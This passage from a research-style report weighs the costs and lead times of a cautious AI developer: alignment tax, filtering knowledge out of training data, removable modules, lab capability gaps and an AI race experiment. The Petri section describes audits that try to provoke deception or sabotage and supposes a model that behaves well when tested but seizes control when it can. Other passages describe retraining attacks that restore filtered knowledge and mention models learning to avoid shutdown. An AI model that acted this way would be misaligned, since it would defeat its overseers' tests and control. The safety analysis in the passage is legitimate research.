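A pivotal act would combine several such pieces. Somebody has to choose the plan, notice when the situation changes and decide what to do about rivals who respond. A general system could do much of this itself. With only specialised systems, people have to do this work, which is safer and in keeping with the minimality principle but takes longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialised system is ready four months earlier than a general one would be, but people need six months longer to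 carry out the act with it. The developer would then need a lead two months longer than it would with a general system.

This disadvantage would be small if a pivotal act had only one unsolved part, a technical problem whose solutions a computer could score. If AlphaFold had been all that a pivotal act still lacked, a developer could have built it without any general AI, well ahead of anyone trying to build one. No pivotal act proposed so far clearly depends on solving a single problem of that kind. A developer that wants to rely on a specialised system would do well to look for such a problem before it starts training.

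## What safety work and capability limits have been measured to cost

The race models include no figures for how far capability limits set a developer back. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with particular knowledge left out and measured what else the models lost. That loss is part of the limiting cost. Others have measured what models lose when developers train them to behave safely, which is part of the alignment tax. A restrained developer faces both the limiting cost and the alignment tax.

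Safety work and capability limits can each reduce a system's performance, raise its cost or delay it. Most measurements are of lost performance, but a restrained developer mainly needs to know the delay, so the losses need to be converted into time.

### From lost performance to lost time

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its *loss* measures how bad those predictions are. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and then more and more slowly, so the same improvement takes more compute later in training.

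Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use this pattern to express damage to a model as wasted computation:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the data, and record its loss throughout.
2. Train the limited model, and measure its final loss on the same kind of text.
3. Find the point in training at which the ordinary model had reached that loss.
4. Divide the compute used up to that point by the compute for the whole run.

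A *compute ratio* of 0.95 means that the limited model is only as good as the ordinary one was 95% of the way through its training. The developer therefore needs about 5% more compute to catch up, since 1 / 0.95 is about 1.05.

Making up for a small rise in loss can take much more compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A model whose loss is 1% too high then needs 1.01²⁰ times the compute, or 22% more, to make up the difference. The developer can use 22% more chips or run the same chips for 22% longer. On a 90-day training run, 22% more time is about 20 days, and 5% more is four or five.

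The conversion makes sense only for lost performance that more training would restore. It also leaves out the months people spend working out how to make a system safe or limited, which may well be the larger part of the expense.

### What safety training does to reasoning

OpenAI used people's judgments of answers to train InstructGPT (2022), a version of its GPT-3 model, to follow instructions. People preferred the new model's answers, but its scores on some standard language tests fell, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by making a fairly simple change, mixing some of the original training text back in.

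Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found larger losses in reasoning models. They trained s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They tested two versions of the examples, one in which the model reasons at length before it refuses and one in which it refuses almost at once. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often the model gave a harmful answer to a harmful question.

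| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but left it worse at mathematics and science than before it learned to reason. Training it on refusals with long reasoning lowered its scores by only seven points, but it still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time.

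The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight advanced chips, which a restrained developer could easily manage. But the developer might not be able to accept the loss of accuracy if its protective task were near the limit of what its system could do.

The size of the loss also varied between models. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only one point on the science test after training on the long-reasoning examples. Huang and colleagues suspect this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled what the trained model would have produced anyway. But the trained model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points on the test, and its harmful answers didn't decrease.

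These results come from a crude method that adds safety at the end with a small set of examples. Other researchers have since tried to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the alignment tax back to 2021 and describes several of these attempts. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) presents a method that picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that can be checked automatically. The method counts any drop in reasoning from the original model as safety tax and aims for none. So a careful developer should probably expect a smaller loss than the 2025 figures show.

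But all of these studies treat safety mainly as refusing harmful requests. A restrained developer needs a system that pursues its operators' aims even when they can't check its work, and none of the studies measures what a developer would have to give up to build one.

### The cost of safety rules

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules cost too little to affect the race. The US bills he considers would require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and would bar them from retaliating against whistleblowers.

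Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests. Alexander puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a large company to run them. Training OpenAI's next major model would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to that cost. People at AI labs told Alexander that the true figure was closer to 1%, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. Later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are located, might add another 1%.

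Alexander says the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and equates this to a lead of one to two years. A 2% rise in US training costs would reduce the compute advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, that would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even a 10% rise would shorten it by only two to four weeks.

These are costs of complying with rules, and a restrained developer has to do far more than comply. Alexander's estimate leaves out the research needed to align a powerful system, and it compares two countries with very different amounts of compute. A developer whose rivals have as many chips as it does has no compute lead to offset these costs.

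A reply to Alexander, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of his points but argues that nobody can separate the cost of safety staff from their effect on everyone else. According to the reply, Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the company down by much more than that. Researchers who have to wait for approval try fewer ideas. The reply doesn't measure the slowdown, and it acknowledges that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth having.

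The objection is still a good one, because safety work can affect a project's budget and schedule very differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety reviews take 1% of the budget but add a day to every ten-day round of experiments. A year's work then takes more than 13 months. Alexander's contacts also named delay as one of the main burdens. His figure of 1 to 2% is believable for spending, but it's a poor guide to how many months a developer would lose.

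### Whether alignment pays for itself

Some people think the alignment tax is negative, meaning that alignment work makes a system better or easier to sell. The usual example is training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety and every major AI company adopted because it makes a much more useful product.

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. One of these is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to get it to deceive, sabotage or help with misuse. A separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said that these automated audits gave researchers, for the first time, an alignment score they could try to improve. Misalignment scores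 fell sharply during 2025, while models became more capable.

This is good evidence that alignment and capability can improve together, although the companies used staff time and compute for alignment that they could have used elsewhere. Rinehart also describes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an exception to the progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so competition evidently doesn't push every developer in the same direction.

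A more serious objection is that competition rewards only the alignment that customers or auditors can see. A model that behaved well during tests but badly when it had a chance to take control would score well on Petri, and customers would be happy with it until it was too late to stop it. Training models to score better on Petri could make such a model more likely. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue when models become ten times more capable, and hopes that developers can learn fast enough to keep up.

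Whether the first part of the tax is negative matters little for the race. If some alignment work pays for itself, rivals building general systems will do it too, so the restrained developer won't fall behind by doing it. The lead that developer needs depends on the work that goes beyond what is profitable. Rinehart's evidence can't show how much of that work there is, because all the companies it covers were selling products.

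### Leaving knowledge out of the training text

A developer can limit what a language model knows by removing a subject from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to biological weapons. A list of suspicious terms flagged about 8% of the documents. The researchers either removed all of these or, in part of the training, kept the ones that a small classifier (a model that sorts text) labeled harmless.

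Models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the removed subject, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, less than 1% of the computation used for training.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. But the unfiltered model was only about nine points better than guessing, so it had little ability to lose.

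Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology. The classifier that did best on their test documents was a large model that would have cost too much to run over all the training text, so they used a much smaller one.

Filtering whole documents out of training data is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, which are hard to separate. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on two medical exams. Compared with a model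 trained on unfiltered data, it was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit a frontier system. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples someone gives it later.

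MIRI expected a system with fewer capabilities to be easier to align, and Rathi and Radford found a loosely similar result. They trained two models to refuse medical questions, and the one whose training data had medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. But this is probably because the filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier than judging whether an action is safe.

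An attacker can get around limits of this kind in two main ways, by training the model further on the missing subject or by supplying the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after it was learned. But the filtered models could still use information supplied with a question, and no defence the researchers tried withstood both attacks together. Even if a restrained developer kept outsiders away from its system entirely, the system could look up the missing information itself if it had access to a library or the internet. The developer would therefore have to control what the system read during use as well as during training.

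### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on good labels, and nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make mistakes matter less by giving the unwanted subject its own small part of the network. In their main experiment, the subject was biology and the text was Wikipedia. The method works as follows:

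1. Reserve a small part of each layer of the network for biology.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, allow only the reserved part to change.
3. On some of the other text, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

Training on text without a reliable label can change the whole network. But in a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the part reserved for Spanish, because the model already handled Spanish there. The same tendency probably explains why the method removed more biology from the Wikipedia model than two kinds of filtering did.

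In exchange, the model learned general knowledge more slowly. Shilov and colleagues put the penalty at 5% of compute in one place and 6% in another. But their filtered models did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered model, because the same amount of training went into fewer subjects.

Roland and colleagues add a separate module for each sensitive subject, so one training run produces a model in which any combination of modules can be switched on. They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Making five versions by filtering the training text takes five runs, while the modular model needed one and came close to the filtered models' results. It also did better when half the text had no label, with a compute ratio on the removed subjects of 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering (lower is better).

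| Experiment | Largest model, in parameters | Knowledge removed | Loss elsewhere | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | None seen | Under 1%, for filtering |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Slight, in biology | A small fraction, for filtering |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Slight, in general knowledge | 5 to 6% |
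| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four technical subjects | Slight | About that of one ordinary run |

Even 6% of a 90-day training run is less than six days. If limiting the AI caused no other delay, it would hardly affect the required lead.

The minimality principle favors filtering because it never produces a complete version of the system, one that has the dangerous knowledge. A developer using removable parts trains that version first, and somebody could steal it or switch it on by mistake before the knowledge is removed. Removable parts suit a company that wants to sell different versions to different customers, but a restrained developer would probably be better off with filtering.

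### Missing facts and missing strategy

In these experiments, the developers removed only a small part of the model's knowledge. Biology made up under 4% of the Wikipedia text, and the blocklist for weapons-related biology caught about 8% of documents. A system built on the minimality principle would be nearly the reverse, excellent in one field with little ability in most others. The effect on performance of removing 4% of the text is weak evidence about the effect of removing 96%.

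A restrained developer would also be trying to remove something different, because it worries less about particular facts than about broad strategic ability, such as planning across many fields, manipulating people, and working out how to avoid being switched off. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a few documents. Filtering has worked much less well for tendencies such as producing toxic text. In some experiments by other researchers, models trained without harmful text were easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

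Strategic ability, too, comes from a wide range of documents. Novels, history, business news and arguments on internet forums are all full of people making plans and guessing what others will do. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would leave very little text. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Making a good plan takes much the same skill whatever the plan is for, as in Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars.

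A developer could take the less ambitious step of removing some material from the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI might deceive people or sabotage their work, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing information about how researchers test and monitor AI. They expect this to help but haven't tested it. It might well keep a system from learning the standard tricks, but a system clever enough for a pivotal act could probably invent its own.

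The models are also small and weak by 2026 standards, and most of the tests measure how well a model predicts text or answers multiple-choice questions. A model that fails such a test in biology may still help with part of a biological task. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation between modules would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The favourable figures in the table therefore apply to the easiest part of a restrained developer's work.

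### Narrow skills that need broad training

If removing nearly everything is impractical, a developer might instead train a model from scratch on only the skill it wants. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives an example where this fails completely.

Their networks receive a string of zeros and ones and have to decide whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Each of the four easy tasks uses its own group of four positions, and the hard task uses all sixteen. Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone.

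This is probably because a network trained with the easy tasks can first learn whether each group is odd or even, and then only has to combine four answers. A network trained without them has to discover a pattern across all sixteen positions at once, with almost no feedback on whether it is getting closer. The narrow training saved no resources in this case because it never produced the skill.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The easy tasks were all parts of the hard one, so the networks needed to learn the right simpler tasks, which is a much weaker requirement than training on everything. A developer that knew the right simpler tasks for its protective task could teach those and leave out the rest. These are obvious for odd and even numbers, but nobody has a list of them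 for designing molecular machines, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to include everything in case it turned out to matter.

The alternative is to train a general model and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this with a Meta language model of about a billion parameters, keeping only its ability to predict Python code. They pruned the model by removing parts of the network, then trained what was left on more Python. This took much less data than training a Python model of the same size from scratch to the same quality of prediction. It also beat distillation, which trains a small model to copy a large one.

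Pruning made the model smaller, but it may not have made it narrow. After enough further training, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model had no separate Python section. The researchers didn't check which other skills survived. In the small networks from the odd-and-even experiment, they found that an unwanted skill often partly came back with a little retraining. An extra step that pushed the network to use fewer of its parts removed the unwanted skill in the networks they tested.

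Pruning is a bad way to save time, whether or not it improves safety, because the developer has to start with a general model and then spend more time cutting it down and checking what remains.

How bad this is depends on what a general model's ability consists of, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. If it is a huge collection of separate skills, a developer could in principle move the few it needs into a small system, and the penalty for limiting the system might stay at a few per cent. If it comes mostly from one general way of solving problems, a narrow system as strong as a general one might not be possible.

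## How far ahead the leaders are and how fast the field moves

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after that release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

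Judged by public models, Anthropic led OpenAI by about a week. Google was a little further behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then about seven weeks old. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this result the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

Removable knowledge modules might add five or six days to a 90-day training run, which would use up most of a one-week lead. But a restrained developer only needs a lead over rivals that won't hold back. If the other leading companies were equally careful, only its lead over less careful developers further behind would matter.

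### Leads over models that anyone can download

The gap researchers have measured by far the most often is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. A group with enough chips can start from the best open-weight model, so this gap roughly limits how far ahead of the rest of the world a leading company can be.

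Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high as each open-weight model on the same index to when the open-weight model was released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

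Moonshot itself was closer than these figures suggest. It released the model in October and published the weights only in November, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute. Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September, so Moonshot took between one and two months to match it.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the leaders on the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found the same model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

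*How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

### Converting index points into months

To turn a gap in capability into time, divide it by the speed at which the field moves:

*months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year*

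Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. At that pace, a seven-point lead amounts to six months. If the field moved twice as fast, the same lead would amount to three months.

Whether faster progress hurts a restrained developer depends on what it needs the time for. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, work that used to take six months may take three. But operators can't approve searches twice as fast, and physical experiments and negotiations with governments may take as long as before.

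The conversion gives the time the field usually takes to gain that many points, but a particular rival can be much quicker. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equaled more than four months by this formula, but OpenAI closed it in about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra, which must have been well under way before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

Direct measurements often give shorter gaps as well. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight points, or four months, behind. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The measured gap is probably shorter partly because the frontier rises in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scored 150 until four months ago, when a new one scored 158. An open model that scores 151 today is four months behind, because that's when a closed model first passed 151. It is also seven points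 behind, which is six months of progress at the usual pace. Progress may also have been faster than 14 points a year.

Small gaps between models are hard to measure. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164. Later Epoch AI newsletters gave them 169 and 166. Neither model had changed, but the gap had grown by one point, equivalent to nearly a month. The order of the two models is much more certain than the size of the gap. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable at 99%.

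### Leads in hacking

Hacking into rivals' computers is one of the pivotal acts that Critch listed, so a restrained developer might care more about its lead in that skill than about its general lead. Four groups have estimated how long such a lead lasts over open-weight models:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, with earlier closed models on a version of the ECI made from cybersecurity tests.
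- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave four to seven months in July 2026. AISI found in December that the gap had broadly held.
- CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.
- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier.

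Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the independent estimates are close to theirs. The skill also works on real software. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 compromised six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help, but failed against Chrome. It worked out the Firefox attacks from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

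These months have already helped defenders. While Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This was a much smaller aim than a pivotal act because it didn't require stopping a rival. A developer planning to disable other AI projects by hacking would have about half a year before anyone could download a similarly capable model. The other leading companies would probably have one much sooner.

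### Whether the gaps are growing

The estimates for 2025 and 2026 show no clear trend in general capability, but the gap in hacking narrowed.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Period | Open-weight gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | 3 months |
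| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some analyses appear to contradict each other because they start from different points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, to between two and three and a half months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model. By Raschka's method, R1 was only 130 days behind. The gap therefore changes much less when measured from R1 than from V3, a month earlier.

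The tests can also change. Raschka avoided making comparisons over time with the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* because different versions of the index contain different tests.

Open-weight developers have stayed within several months of the frontier even as progress there sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Followers had to improve just as quickly to keep the gap steady, and on these measurements they mostly did.

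Smaller groups eventually catch up too. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the capabilities of frontier models within a year. If a level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, a very large number of groups could become general rivals about a year after the leader reaches it.

### Chips in the United States and China

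China is much further behind in computing power than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, but it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

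Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, company statements and other evidence that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which serve as a common unit. The world's largest AI data center had the equivalent of about 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger is more than two years behind. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about three years after the largest site passed that size.

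Huawei can't easily make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computation from each gigabyte, which together give it about 200 times Huawei's computing output. For 2028, the estimates are 11 times the memory and 9 times the computation per gigabyte, or about 100 times the output.

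Politics could change this faster than manufacturing could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Some chips already arrive illegally. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

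Scott Alexander equated a tenfold advantage in compute to a lead of one to two years. But Chinese models have been only months behind American ones, and China's best open-weight model is ahead of America's. An advantage in chips evidently doesn't produce an equal advantage in models. American compute is also divided among several competing companies, and Chinese companies can learn from what they all release.

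A restrained developer in the United States therefore shouldn't treat the national compute gap as its own lead. But compute may become more valuable if AI systems take over more of AI research, because a developer with seven times the chips could then run roughly seven times as many AI researchers and experiments.

### What public scores miss

All these comparisons begin when a company releases a model, but it may have had the model for months by then. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lead is:

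*actual lead = public lead + months the leader kept its model private − months the follower kept its own private*

If a careful leader tests its model for four months before release and a careless follower releases after one, a three-month gap between the releases means the leader is six months ahead in development. If the follower is the more careful of the two, the gap between releases overstates the leader's advantage. A restrained developer knows how long it held its own models before release, but it usually has to guess how long other developers held theirs.

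Secret methods are even harder to account for, because a company may discover a better way to train models before using it in any of them. Reasoning training shows how much such a discovery can matter. Models without it have gained about 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier since September 2024. An estimate of OpenAI's lead based on public scores in August 2024 would have missed this method, which went on to speed up progress across the field.

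Two public models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Epoch AI graded models on tasks from its own work, such as writing short research articles, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the ECI. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, while the older Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. A restrained developer needs to be ahead in the abilities that its protective task requires, so a general index could make its position look better or worse than it is.

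### When AI speeds up AI research

Once AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, a lead can grow by itself, because the leader uses the best system to build a better one and so improves faster than its followers. A developer that keeps such systems out of its own research gives up this advantage.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

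If AI's help doubled the speed of research, a developer that did without it would quickly fall behind. If two developers started level, and one gained 28 ECI points a year with AI's help while the other gained 14 without it, then after six months the first would have gained 14 points and the second 7. The slower developer would need another six months to reach its rival's current position, so each month without AI's help would put it another month behind. A restrained developer that began with a lead of 3.5 points, or three months of progress at the old pace, would lose all of it in three months. If AI tripled the speed of research instead, each month without its help would put a developer another two months behind.

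*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, examines the judgment needed to choose experiments, which is one part of research. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every test, ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt among 24 human experts on each problem, Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. The efficiency of such models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

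This weakens the argument that a developer could let AI write the code, have people choose the experiments, and lose little. On problems like these, its people would use more than twice the compute to learn the same amount. The developer could buy access to a rival's released model instead of building an AI researcher itself. But if efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a tool three months older than the one its rival uses internally would be half as efficient.

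Running experiments efficiently is only part of research. On Epoch AI's own work, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth studying, which TasteVal didn't test because it supplied the problems.

So far, AI-accelerated research has not clearly separated the leaders from the rest. OpenAI matched Anthropic's record within about a week, and the open-weight gap in December 2026 was about the same as a year before. Several companies may have sped up together, which would leave the gaps between them unchanged. A growing gap between private models would not show up in public scores either. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is only one result.

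A developer that limits its use of AI could still let AI work on alignment while people did the capability research. This would shorten the safety work without making the system more powerful. The developer would still fall behind a rival that used AI for everything, and a model good enough to design alignment experiments could probably design capability experiments too. The developer would have to stop its own staff from using the model for capability research, even though they would know how much faster it could make their work.

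### How leads leak

A follower can both do its own research and learn from the leader. Anthropic told METR that the redacted evidence could speed up other developers. A developer that wants to keep its lead has to hide many such details.

Publication is the most open way for followers to catch up. Research papers let them skip experiments that others have already run, and published weights let them skip training a model. A leader's secrecy doesn't prevent this if someone else publishes. Since November 2026, any company with enough chips has been able to start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret. It would still need skilled people and better methods to improve on it.

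People carry knowledge between companies too. A researcher who changes jobs can't take a trained model along, but may remember which methods worked and which failed. Epoch AI lists a 2026 article by Anson Ho on whether Chinese and open-model companies can keep up through talent, among other things. A secretive developer can divide knowledge among its teams so that nobody knows everything, but this also slows its own research.

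A follower can also distill a rival's model by training on its answers, which requires no access to the rival's staff or computers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They had not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

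Distillation works well when the follower has access to the stronger model. NVIDIA's small programming model, for example, made most of its progress by imitating a stronger one. A company that sells its best model can limit suspicious accounts but can't stop answering questions. A restrained developer is better placed because it doesn't have to sell its system, and rivals can't distill a system they have never been able to use.

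Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from each of these routes, so nobody knows how many months secrecy would add to a lead. Chinese developers have stayed close with a small share of the world's chips, which could mean they learn a lot from the leaders or that their own research is very good. The less they depend on the leaders, the less a restrained developer would gain by hiding its work.

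Theft could end a lead in a day. Publications and staff moves usually reveal a method, which a follower needs time and compute to apply, but stolen weights give the thief a finished system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite ratings that put AI companies' security generally well below the level needed to stop a powerful state. A thief who took a limited system would also get its limits, but could try to train the missing abilities back in.

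## How people and companies behave when restraint means falling behind

A developer that leads by a few weeks or months may lose first place if it slows down. Formal models rest on assumptions about how developers would react. Researchers have also tested how people and language models behave in simple races, and during 2026 some AI companies had to decide whether to slow down.

### A race between strangers

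In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online played two companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points each round:

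| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. If the winner had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

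These rules reward a player for getting even slightly ahead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe tie, and each gets 59 points. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins with 110.4 points but has a 10% risk of losing them, so the average is about 99 points. The other player gets less than 9 points.

The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 58% of the time after the first round. The rate was 56% both for people facing a maximum risk of 60% and for those facing 90%, although the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the rate was 64%. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices, though the researchers had expected it to.

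The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. When a player had chosen Safe in a roughly level race, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80% to 90%.

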